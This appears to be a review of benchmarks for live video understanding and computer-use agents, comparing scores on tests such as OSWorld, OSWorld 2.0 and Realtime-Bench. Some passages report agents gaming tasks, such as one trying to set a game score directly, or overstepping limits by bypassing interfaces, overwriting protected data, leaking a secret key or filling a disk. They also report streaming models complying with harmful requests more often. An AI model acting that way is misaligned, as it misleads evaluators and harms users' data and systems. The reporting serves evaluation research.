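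The questions about picture and sound come close to such a check. Lin and colleagues designed them so that a model would need both. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images and text but no sound, scored 41.9% in the tests that Lu and colleagues ran. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then:

expected score = k + (1 − k) / 4

By this formula, Qwen3-VL-8B could answer about 23% of the questions without guessing, though it should have been unable to answer any of them. Captions on the screen may have helped, or some wrong options may have been easy to rule out. MiniCPM-o-4.5, which can take in sound, scored no better, at 42.1%.

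In *X-Stream*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem when they wrote questions about two to five videos playing at once. If one video shows a man who sits throughout, and the question is what he was doing when a goal was scored in the other, a model can answer "sitting" without finding the goal. The researchers therefore kept a question only if a strong model answered it correctly with all the videos and failed with each one alone. Most leading models scored only about 50% on the remaining questions.

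Open-ended answers make guessing harder and can expose an explanation that is plausible but incomplete. In one clip from *FastBench* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), someone removes a wooden board from between the metal rods of a capacitor, the rods touch, and sparks fly. When the researchers asked why, Gemini 3.5 Flash replied that a high-voltage capacitor had discharged through a short circuit. The reply leaves out the board and could be guessed from the sparks alone, but it might have been enough to pick the right option on a multiple-choice test. The drawback is that open-ended answers are harder to mark, and FastBench relies on another language model to do it, which can make mistakes.

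### Fast scenes

FastBench tests understanding of events too brief for most live systems. Hu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro propose 16,702 questions about short clips of sport, video games, card tricks, hunting animals and other fast action. Their software discarded any question the model could answer from two frames a second. It then checked the remaining answers against the paths of tracked objects, which in one case corrected a count of punches from two to three. Three rounds of human review reduced the set to 306 questions.

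Each model receives the clip one second at a time and at every step either stays silent or answers. An answer scores zero if it comes too early or more than four seconds after the event ends.

Every model also has the same limit on how much video it can hold, equivalent to 120 full-HD frames. Within that limit, Hu and colleagues varied the frame rate for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Frames a second | Full-HD video held | All questions | Questions about the past |
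|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 seconds | 32.9% | 28.3% |
| 8 | 15 seconds | 40.5% | 42.5% |
| 24 | 5 seconds | 44.6% | 46.2% |
| 30 | 4 seconds | 42.1% | 37.5% |

The model and the questions stayed the same, so this is good evidence that a higher frame rate helps with fast events. The drop at 30 frames a second is less certain, because only about 65 of the questions concern the past and a fall of nearly nine points is about six questions.

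Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest among unmodified models at the sparse frame rate, with 50.7% compared with 46.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AURA scored 32.1%, slightly less than the model it is based on. Gemini's score rose to 55.3% at 30 frames a second, and to 57.5% when the researchers raised the frame rate only around the moments that mattered. In live use, those moments can't be identified in advance. Gemini scored 52.2% when it had to decide when to examine the video more closely.

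These figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would need a high frame rate, because Hu and colleagues kept only questions that need one. The percentages must also reflect partial marks or an average over several runs, because Qwen3-VL-8B scored 2.5% on a category with only eight questions.

### Speaking without a prompt

A cook who asks to hear when the water boils needs one alert. Someone who wants a running count of customers entering a shop needs many, and the assistant has to stay quiet in between. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SVUBench*, test standing requests of this kind, with 62,881 moments at which a model should speak. Each has its own time window, and an answer earns less credit the later it comes within the window. The score also falls when a model misses events or talks too much:

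score = 100 × 2 × credit earned / (events + responses)

If ten customers enter the shop, a model that promptly reports five of them and outputs nothing else scores 67. A model that promptly reports all ten but also responds 90 other times scores 18.

Liang and colleagues tested 17 models, with one chance to speak each second. The best, the 11-billion-parameter MOSS-VL-Realtime, scored 14.6 out of 100. In their analysis of failures, models missed between 64% and 84% of the windows. The researchers then marked three models again, once for content alone and once for timing alone:

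| Model | Full score | Content | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 8.1 | 63.0 | 13.0 |
| MOSS-VL-Realtime | 14.6 | 22.3 | 24.2 |
| JoyAI-VL-Interaction | 12.7 | 21.4 | 20.1 |

DeepSeek's general model often gave the right answer but at the wrong time. The two models built for streaming timed their answers somewhat better but got far more of them wrong. DeepSeek's content score may be slightly too high, because the measure doesn't penalize repetition and a model that responds more often has more chances to be right.

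Scores were lower on longer clips. MOSS-VL-Realtime's score fell from 19.6 on clips of five to ten minutes to 7.3 on clips of more than half an hour. The best average score was 9.2 when the request arrived partway through a video and the model also had to list the relevant events so far.

Lu and colleagues saw problems much sooner with MiniCPM-o-4.5, which in its live mode often fell silent and could give irrelevant answers on streams of more than two minutes. They give no figures, and they were developing a competing model. They turned the live mode off for their benchmarks, so MiniCPM-o-4.5's score of 62.7% on StreamingBench comes from a mode in which it doesn't behave as a live assistant.

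Liang and colleagues accessed only one model, DeepSeek's, through a commercial API, and they didn't test Gemini 4 Live, whose proactive video feature is meant to let it speak unprompted. SVUBench is good evidence that speaking unprompted is hard for current open models, but it doesn't show how well the commercial live services do it.

### What a model loses when it goes live

Developers usually make a streaming model by giving an ordinary one further training. Yang, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Streaming Tax*, measured the cost for six streaming models by comparing three set-ups: the original model with the complete video, the streaming model with the complete video, and the streaming model with the video arriving as a stream. This splits the total change in score into two parts:

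total change = change from retraining + change from streaming

Retraining the models for streaming reduced their scores on three video benchmarks only slightly, by less than three points on average, when they and the original models had the complete video. Running the retrained models as a stream reduced scores more, with drops in 16 of 18 comparisons.

One reason for the low scores was that models did not always reply. MMDuet hardly ever did, so it scored 0.8% on Video-MME, a test of questions about complete videos. When Yang and colleagues forced it to answer from the same memory, it scored 66.0%. Failing to reply may also have lowered GPT-Realtime-2's scores in Thinking Machines Lab's tests.

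The other reason was that AURA and a model called ThinkStream discard old frames as they go. Restoring those frames brought AURA to within 0.3 points of its score with the complete video, while ThinkStream stayed 7.3 points short of its own. Keeping a few earlier frames alongside the most recent ones also improved both models without using extra memory.

This is compatible with the four-frame baseline's success because the two benchmarks use different kinds of questions. Video-MME's questions are about a whole video after it has ended, while StreamingBench's visual questions are often about what is happening "right now", and the last few frames are often enough to answer those.

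Retraining also changed how the models handled dangerous requests. With complete videos, five of the six streaming models complied with harmful requests more often than the models they were retrained from. The rate fell by 33 points on average when the models ran as a stream, but five of them simply left between 66.5% and 99.8% of a sample of harmful requests unanswered. Five of the six also answered fewer harmless questions. Users can't rely on this silence, because changing the prompt can remove it. When Yang and colleagues removed AURA's streaming instructions, the share of harmful requests that it put off answering dropped from 62% to 2%.

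### Why a clip can't test action

The results suggest that models perceive video fairly well when little changes between frames. Small open models now correctly answer about four in five multiple-choice questions about what is happening at that moment in the video. They do much worse on fast events, and most of the evidence suggests that models are poor at judging when to speak.

Even the tests that score timing measure only part of it. SVUBench dates an answer by the last frame the model had received when it began to write. Writing time doesn't count, so a model that needs eight seconds to write a warning gets the same mark as one that needs half a second. The score measures whether the model recognised the right moment, but the user might still hear about it too late. Lu and colleagues measured AURA's speed in a separate test, where its first piece of text took an average of 75 milliseconds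 to appear during a five-minute stream. That is fast, but the test doesn't show how accurate the answers were at that speed.

A recorded clip also stays the same whatever the model does. If the model outputs "turn down the heat", the milk in the clip still boils over, and researchers can't tell whether the warning came early enough to have prevented it. A recording of an airline's website could test whether a model detects seat 14C changing colour, but not whether it can click on the seat, or detect and correct a wrong click, as a computer-use agent must. Testing those abilities requires a screen that responds to the agent and also changes by itself.

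*AskStream* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives models slightly more influence over what they see. At each step, a model can wait, answer or ask for something it lacks, such as a clearer picture or another camera angle. If it asks for the right thing at the right time, it receives it. A good question can therefore change which recording the model sees next, but not the events in that recording. In one experiment with blurred video, receiving the missing evidence raised accuracy from 42.3% to 62.3%, almost the same as with clear video from the start. But models seldom managed the whole exchange. On a combined score for asking and answering, the best general model got 52.2 out of 100 and the best streaming model got 7.2.

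## Computer-use tests in which the screen waits for the model

In April 2024 XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released *OSWorld*, which tests whether an agent can operate a complete computer inside a virtual machine. The agent can open programs, edit files and browse the web. The screen shows the result of each action, but little else on it changes. If the agent takes a minute to choose its next click in a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet still looks the same, so a slow agent can earn the same score as a fast one.

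### How OSWorld works

In 2025 Epoch AI inspected every task in OSWorld. Each one starts with an instruction and a desktop running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, sometimes with programs already open. In one task, a picture is open in the image editor GIMP, and the model must fill the background layer with green without changing the object layer. The model operates the computer by writing short lines of Python that move the pointer, click or type. When the model has finished, a script checks only the final state of the machine.

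The GIMP task takes at least six actions, which is the median for all the tasks. Only about 5% need more than 50. In one of the longest, which takes 104 actions, the agent marks students' multiple-choice exams and enters the scores in a spreadsheet. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the program lacks the feature the user asks for. The agent passes these by reporting that they can't be done.

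Most evaluators leave out the eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks that need Google Drive. When OSWorld was released, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. The human score is a fairly low standard. The testers were college students, and Epoch AI expects that some of them had to learn programs such as GIMP during the test. Ambiguous instructions and faulty tasks probably lowered their score too. gentic.news, a site that tracks agents' scores, calls 72.4% the "human-expert baseline", which overstates the students' expertise.

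### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In July 2025 XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, which changed most of the instructions and checking scripts. Many later publications omit the word "Verified", so scores from the two versions often appear under one name; they are listed separately in the table. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*, and the later ones come from Yutori's copy of the official results. All the Verified scores are for single models that had no separate channel for running code.

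| Date | Version | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Original | Best model at release | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
| July 2025 | Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Verified | Holo3 | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

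Companies also report their own figures, such as the 83.4% for Opus 4.8 that The Decoder took from Google's table in June.

Most of this rise must be real, because no plausible change to the test could turn 12% into 86%. Smaller differences are harder to interpret, because the same model's score also depends on its step limit and its harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% in a harness from the company Pointer that also let it run code.

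Most of the official results also come from a single run. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% in August, and that score has a margin of error of about four points either way if each of the 361 tasks is an independent draw. Fable 5's 2.6-point lead over Opus 5 could therefore be luck.

### Scripts and faulty tasks

Epoch AI inspected the tasks partly to find out how much of the score depends on using the screen. About 15% of the tasks need only the command line. In one, a user wants help force-quitting a frozen word processor from the command line. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with a script. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would drag or copy the values, but an agent can write a few lines of Python.

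Agents do use code instead of the graphical interface. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two software packages for handling spreadsheets when the task was to put contact details into a table. OSWorld does not penalise this, and a user who wants a finished table may not mind. But better programming can raise a model's score on nearly half the test, so a model could gain twenty points without getting any better at using a mouse.

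Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one, the script's answer to a calculation based on an average is 24.93, but the right answer appears to be 25.27. In another, the user asks for hire cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the script fails any agent that doesn't set both times to noon, which the user never mentioned. Errors can also help the agent. In one task, the user asks to zoom out a little because the cells of a spreadsheet are too big, and the script passes an agent that shrinks the page to an unreadable 10%.

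The highest achievable score is uncertain. If all the faulty tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could score much above 90%, roughly the score of the best system on Yutori's list. But some faulty tasks are too easy, and XLANG Lab has kept correcting others. About 10% of the instructions changed between the July 2025 release and Epoch AI's inspection, and another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites that can change. A score from 2026 may therefore reflect a slightly easier or harder test than one from 2025.

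Some tasks mainly test whether the agent can guess what the user meant. One asks it to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it, so an agent that can do both still fails if it guesses wrong. One of Epoch AI's two inspectors found this ambiguous, while the other thought it more clearly meant the text.

### Grading the steps as well as the result

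A check of the final state doesn't show where a failed run went wrong. An agent that mistyped a file name and an agent that never found the right menu both score zero, although a developer would have to fix the two errors differently.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, about nine per task. Language models judge whether the agent met each subgoal, and Dong used more than 67,000 human annotations to ground the evaluation. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this benchmark and 83.4% on OSWorld. Part of the gap might come from runs that reached the right result by an unexpected route, since these would pass a check of the final state but might fail a check against a list of expected steps. Dong also found that agents misclicked and took actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

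### OSWorld 2.0

By the summer of 2026, agents had reached a success rate of 83% on the original OSWorld test. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), from XLANG Lab, argues that this score misleadingly suggests agents can do most desktop work, because the test's tasks are so short. The paper introduces a new test with 108 much longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions for each, compared with about 30 on the original test.

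In one task, the agent has to claim back an employee's travel costs. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in an email account, matches them with charges on a bank's website and copies personal details from an earlier claim. A new email can arrive partway through and change what the claim should say. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user, who is played by another language model. XLANG Lab hosts the bank, the email service and 29 other websites itself so that, unlike live sites, they stay the same between runs.

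Scripts then check the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Language models grade what scripts can't, such as whether an email suits its context, and their grades account for 11.5% of the total score. Two people worked through each task to check that it was possible.

The launch results, with up to 500 steps per task, were much lower than those on OSWorld-Verified:

| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score | Cost per task |
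|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |

At these rates, Opus 4.8 cost about $350 per completed task, and GPT-5.5 about $200. Someone would also have to check which tasks the models had completed.

Longer tasks were harder for agents. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But length explains only part of the difficulty, since 44% of the tasks that people finish within half an hour were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. Yuan and colleagues conclude that time horizons measured on programming tasks carry over only partially to computer use, which is a reason for caution about any horizon calculated from an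 OSWorld score.

An agent can get a full score and still do harm. In one task, an agent can upload a project to a code-sharing site as instructed but publish a secret key along with it. In another, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. Yuan and colleagues report such side effects separately from the score.

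In most OSWorld 2.0 tasks, the screen still waits for the model. New messages arrive while the agent works in ten tasks, and the screen keeps moving in six. In the others, a model can take any amount of time to think without missing anything.

### Full completion and partial scores

In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so it isn't comparable with the 20.6% from June, which is the share of tasks completed in full.

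Suppose an agent has to book ten trips in a test, and each booking has five equally weighted parts: choosing the flight, entering the passenger's details, selecting an aisle seat, adding a suitcase and saving the receipt. On every trip, one agent does everything except save the receipt, so its partial score is 80% and its full-completion rate is 0%. A second agent books eight trips perfectly and never starts the other two, so it scores 80% on both measures. A traveller would probably prefer the second agent, and would at least want to know which one they had.

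A partial score of 72.6% is therefore compatible with any full-completion rate from 0% to 72.6%. OpenAI's launch page doesn't give Astra's full-completion rate. The nearest available comparison is Simular's agent Sai, which had a partial score of 73.0% and completed 28.25% of the tasks, according to the tracking site Steel.dev. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, misread Sai's 73% as meaning that it could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help.

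The two measures together are more informative than either alone. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, so on the tasks it didn't complete, it earned an average of 43% of the credit:

(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) = 0.43

Most of the agent's failures were not near misses. It completed 20.6% of the tasks. If it had been equally likely to pass each of a task's 27 equally weighted checkpoints, independently of the others, that completion rate would have required it to pass about 94% of all checkpoints. It passed far fewer, so some tasks must have gone very well and others badly.

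Work that earns partial credit may or may not be useful to the user, depending on the task. If a model translates half of a set of slides, the user has only the other half left to do. But an expense claim with the right receipts and the wrong account code may be rejected, and finding the mistake could take longer than filling in the form.

OpenAI's figure also differs from the launch results in that it comes from a revised version of the test released in August, covers only the tasks that work without internet access, and is the best result at any reasoning setting. OpenAI's comparison avoids most of these problems because it gives partial scores on the same offline set, with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra led Opus 5 by 2.4 points, a much smaller gain than the jump from 20.6%.

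### Full-completion results since June

Snorkel AI, a data company that helped to build OSWorld 2.0, publishes both measures on its leaderboard. Steel.dev collects other results, including those that companies report about themselves. By late November, they included:

| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
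| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, same listed settings |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |

The two results for Opus 5 are nearly 13 points apart, with no explanation on the leaderboard. The runs may have used different releases of the benchmark, and Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases have different tasks and grading. The higher figure would correspond to 47.9 of the 108 tasks, so that run must have covered fewer tasks or the score must be an average over several attempts.

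Even the lower result is well above the 20.6% from June. The best agents improved substantially in five months, but still completed fewer than half the tasks. OSWorld-Verified is now of little use for distinguishing the leading models. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both scored 83.4% on it, but Opus 5 completed at least 50% more tasks than Opus 4.8 on the longer test.

Harnesses make the comparison even harder. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that gives a model both mouse controls and a command line on OSWorld 2.0. The same model configuration performs the tasks, simulates the user and grades the parts of the result that scripts can't check. This might bias the result in the model's favour, though only a small share of the score depends on its grading.

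Newer launches haven't settled the matter. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on another test, Agents' Last Exam. Those scores also gave partial credit, and they covered 122 tasks for Astra but only 113 for Fable.

### Whether computer use is solved

In June 2026, gentic.news counted about ten models above the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified, a result that on its own could reasonably suggest computer use was nearly solved. In July, Steelman Labs concluded from OSWorld 2.0 that it was far from solved. Much of this disagreement is about which tasks should count. The tasks in OSWorld-Verified take about six clicks, while those in OSWorld 2.0 take most of a morning.

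Steelman Labs also cited a best result of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, but that is weaker evidence of how well models use screens. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes the benchmark as more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields, which agents carry out through both graphical programs and the command line. Yuan and colleagues note that only 34% of its public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, so an agent could fail most of the others for reasons unrelated to operating a graphical interface.

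The July figures are also out of date. Snorkel AI now lists a pass rate of 46.9% for Fable 5.2 on a revised version of Agents' Last Exam. Opus 5 made its gains without the separate mouse-control system that Steelman Labs is developing, which counts against the lab's claim that larger models and more tokens are "a dead end" for computer use.

#### How often agents avoid the screen

Steelman Labs also claims that agents scored as well as they did by bypassing the interface. It says they did this in most tasks. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the address where the site sends bookings, and sent one there itself. In a game-playing task, Opus 4.7 tried to set its score to 150 directly "to be safe".

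Yuan and colleagues counted fewer cases. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from an application in about 14%. The counts probably differ because people define avoidance differently. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, direct requests and file edits, and someone who counts all of that as avoidance will say "most". That definition covers normal computer use, such as writing a script to edit a spreadsheet, as well as cheating, such as giving oneself points in a game.

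Shortcuts can also cause errors. In a task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited a workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 relied more on the visible interface and kept the workbook intact, but missed a colleague's message approving one of the purchases.

#### Clicking or keeping track

Steelman Labs thinks poor mouse control is the main bottleneck. But Yuan and colleagues found in the runs that agents carry out individual actions well but lose track of the job. The agents forget a required file format, overlook a new message or submit a form without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing their own mistakes.

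Agents have become better at locating where to click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right spot in a screenshot of professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steelman Labs could reply that agents which avoid clicking will have few failed clicks, and Dong's results suggest that agents still misplace some clicks.

Opus 4.7 divided its effort equally between the screen and code and completed 18.2% of the tasks, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5, which relied less on clicking. If clicking were the main problem, Opus 4.7 should probably have done worse. The result fits the view that on long tasks, at least when the screen holds still, keeping track of the job is harder than clicking, but the evidence is weak because the two models differ in many other ways.

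#### Personal trials

People who try an agent on their own tasks often judge it sooner than researchers do. The journalist Timothy B. Lee asked OpenAI's Operator to fill an online shopping cart with 16 groceries. Operator took more than 30 minutes and needed his help several times, while he did the same job by hand in under four minutes. In *Initial Impressions of OpenAI’s Agents*, Furze (2025) describes asking a later OpenAI agent to make slides from his articles on teaching AI ethics. He was unimpressed, and noted that the agent made the slides by writing code, which ChatGPT had been able to do since 2023.

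In *On Computer Use* (2026), a developer writes that by August 2026 he was giving most of his work to an agent he calls Jeff. While driving, he might ask it to check whether a tour on a government booking site still had places.

These accounts are useful because somebody wanted the tasks done, and because Lee timed himself as well as the agent. An OSWorld score doesn't penalise an agent for taking eight times as long as its user. But the three writers used different products on different jobs, and each chose what to try. Mistakes also matter much less when checking for free places than when filling in a visa application, one of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

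Agents may already look faster on long jobs. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both times are shorter than the 1.6 hours a person needs for the median task in the full set, but OpenAI's times come from a simulation and include tasks the agent didn't complete.

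## Tests in which the screen keeps moving

OSWorld doesn't penalize slow agents, because the screen stays the same until the agent acts. Several newer tests let the screen change while the model computes, so a correct click can arrive too late. The most detailed of them, *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gave 12 models 50 short tasks. Thirty are web tasks, such as reserving a cinema seat before someone else takes it, or winning a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. The other 20 are games, such as steering a snake until it has eaten five apples.

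The model receives at most one screenshot a second and responds to each with one action. Each screenshot comes with a list of labeled clickable items, so the model can reply "click P1" without working out coordinates. Tang and colleagues added these labels so that poor aim wouldn't be mistaken for poor timing.

### Three clocks

Tang and colleagues ran the tasks under three different rules for time. On the wall clock, the task continues for as long as the model's reply really takes, including any wait for the company's servers. On the paused clock, the task stands still during the reply and then moves on by one second. On the token clock, it advances by a fixed amount for every token the model generates, however fast or slow the model's servers are:

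delay = tokens generated / (tokens per interval × frames per second)

"Tokens per interval" is the number of tokens that take up the time between two screenshots. In the main test this was 64, with one screenshot a second. If a model generates 640 tokens before clicking on a cinema seat, the delay is 640 / (64 × 1), or 10 seconds. The model never receives the screenshots from those 10 seconds, and if another customer takes the seat after four seconds, the click comes too late. A model that generated 64 tokens would have clicked after one second and got the seat.

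The paused clock measures whether a model can do the task at all, and the wall clock measures what a user would get. The token clock still counts long reasoning against a model but removes the effect of fast or busy servers. However, it runs at a chosen rate that doesn't match every model's actual speed. In a game of Gomoku, where players have ten seconds to place each stone, Gemini 3.8 Flash generated 1,501 tokens in 12.5 seconds of real time and missed its turn. The same reply would have taken about 23 seconds on the token clock.

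### Scores on each clock

GPT-6 Astra did best in real time, completing 44% of the tasks in its best run. At high reasoning effort, it averaged 42.7% over three runs. It completed 18 of the 50 tasks (36%) in all three runs, seven in only some and 25 in none, so a second attempt wouldn't have helped with most of the tasks it couldn't complete reliably.

Tang and colleagues ran six of the models, not including Astra, on all three clocks. These are the success rates at low reasoning effort, with the wall-clock figures averaged over three runs:

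| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 44% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 54% | 27% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 24% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 34% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22% | 2% | 13% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16% | 22% | 15% |

Opus 5 lost even more at high effort. It completed 35 of the 50 tasks (70%) on the paused clock, 15 (30%) on the token clock and seven (14%) in its first wall-clock run. Each task is worth two percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little, but this drop is far too large to be luck.

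GPT-Realtime-2, a live model built for fast conversation, gained almost nothing when the clock was paused, so its main problem was evidently the tasks themselves rather than its speed. At low effort it took an average of 1.6 seconds to choose an action, while most of the ordinary models took between three and five. At high effort, it ranked third of the six models on the wall clock but fifth on the token clock, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live fell from joint fourth to last. On the token clock, all four ordinary models beat both live ones at either effort setting. Tang and colleagues suggest that fast servers may explain the live models' better ranking on the wall clock.

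That reading is fair, but the token clock can understate the practical value of a small, fast model, because a user who needs a seat booked quickly also benefits from fast servers. Live models weren't always fast in this test. Gemini 3.8 Live took 3.3 seconds per action, about the same as GPT-6 Astra at low effort, and completed 6% of the tasks.

The fastest system, Jev 1.13, chooses from a list of possible actions and doesn't write text. It took 0.47 seconds per decision and averaged 12%, which Tang and colleagues cite as evidence that speed alone isn't enough. That average understates how well Jev did on the tasks it attempted. Jev can't take in images, so it attempted only the web tasks, and its published scores make sense only if the 20 games count as failures. It completed about 20% of the web tasks, which is still far below Astra's 52.2% and supports the same conclusion.

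### When more reasoning hurts

On the paused clock, all six models did better at high reasoning effort than at low. On the token clock, high effort lowered Opus 5's score from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%.

Averaged over three runs, all six models did worse on the wall clock at high effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 18.0% to 10.7%. Astra scored about the same at both settings. Tang and colleagues describe the effect as mixed because Gemini 3.1 Flash Live rose from 6% to 8%, but those figures come from the first run alone.

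When Tang and colleagues doubled the number of tokens per second from 64 to 128, which halves the delay, Opus 5's score at low effort rose from 44% to 56%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score stayed between 54% and 60% at every rate, perhaps because its replies at low effort were short enough to fit in the time available.

Given these results, a fixed reasoning setting looks like a poor design for an agent on a moving screen. In Tetris, for example, a model has time to compare several positions while a piece is high above the stack, but not when the piece is about to land. Tang and colleagues propose training models to adjust the length of their reasoning to the time available. Reasoning for too long, as in the Gomoku game, was the main cause of 19% of the failures they could explain.

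### Why the attempts failed

Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review each failed wall-clock attempt and assign it one main cause. It attributed 41% of the 2,326 failures to timing. This total comprises the 19% in which the tested model reasoned for too long, the 13% in which it acted when it should have waited or waited when it should have acted, and the 9% in which it lost track of a change on the screen.

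In one task, the agent had to close bookings for two cancelled cruises. GPT-5.6 Sol closed both, but an update at 100 seconds reopened bookings for the 13:00 cruise. A screenshot showing the change reached the model six seconds later, but the model waited ten seconds and moved on, leaving the cancelled cruise on sale. In a driving game, Astra received an image showing a gap in the road ahead and clear pavement to the right. It chose to wait a second and crashed.

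Models without adjustable reasoning almost never failed by reasoning for too long, but 26% of their failures came from acting or waiting at the wrong moment, about twice the share for other models.

The 41% figure could be too high or too low. It excludes attempts that ran out of time because the servers were slow, which are counted under "incomplete trials", a category that makes up another 20.6% of the failures. Astra also labelled all the failures, including its own. Tang and colleagues used software to check that each label was consistent with the official result, but a consistent label could still name the wrong cause.

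### People against agents

Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people online and had five of them try each task. In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. On the web tasks, people succeeded 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for Astra.

The result for games is easy to believe because people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds per action. But people also watched the game continuously, while the agents got only one picture a second, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of slow decisions from the effect of missing frames.

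The web result is more surprising, because people succeeded in only 11 of 150 attempts (7.3%) at tasks that Tang and colleagues designed to be feasible for them. They suggest that people needed more time to understand the unfamiliar rules, but participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, and the instructions stayed on the screen. The rules must have been hard to apply quickly, even just after reading them. Each attempt at a given task was by a different person, so nobody could practise it. A clerk who closes cruise bookings every day would probably do much better. Letting the same people try each task several times would show how much of the gap is due to unfamiliarity.

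Overall, people completed about 33% of the tasks and Astra about 43%, but this ranking depends on the mix of tasks. If there were 20 web tasks and 30 games, and success rates on each type stayed the same, people would lead by about 46% to 38%.

### Giving the agent more to look at

Unlike Realtime-Bench, which varies the clock and keeps the input the same, *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) leaves the clock running and varies the input. Its test, DynaCU-Bench, has 100 browser tasks involving podcasts, meetings, phone calls, dashboards, rotating product displays, brief notifications and games. An agent may have to accept a cookie banner before it disappears, or count how many customer reviews contain the word "excellent" on a page that shows one at a time.

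An ordinary agent gets one screenshot every three to five seconds and no sound. Li and Shi's software, the Agent-Computer Observation Interface, sits between the browser and the model and adds three things:

- It captures the screen about three times a second, skips frames in which fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed, and sends up to five of the rest with the next screenshot.
- It transcribes any speech.
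- It has the model write a short note about what is new on the screen, and keeps the notes after the pictures have gone.

In one meeting task, a speaker announces that the launch date has moved to April 28th. The ordinary agent waited through all 15 of its permitted steps, because the date never appeared on the slide. With the transcript, the agent filled in the date on its second step. Li and Shi chose this example to illustrate the mechanism, so it isn't a typical case, but the overall gains were large too:

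| Model | Screenshots only | With the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 69% |
| Grok-4.3 | 25% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 45% |
| Fara-7B | 17% | 34% |

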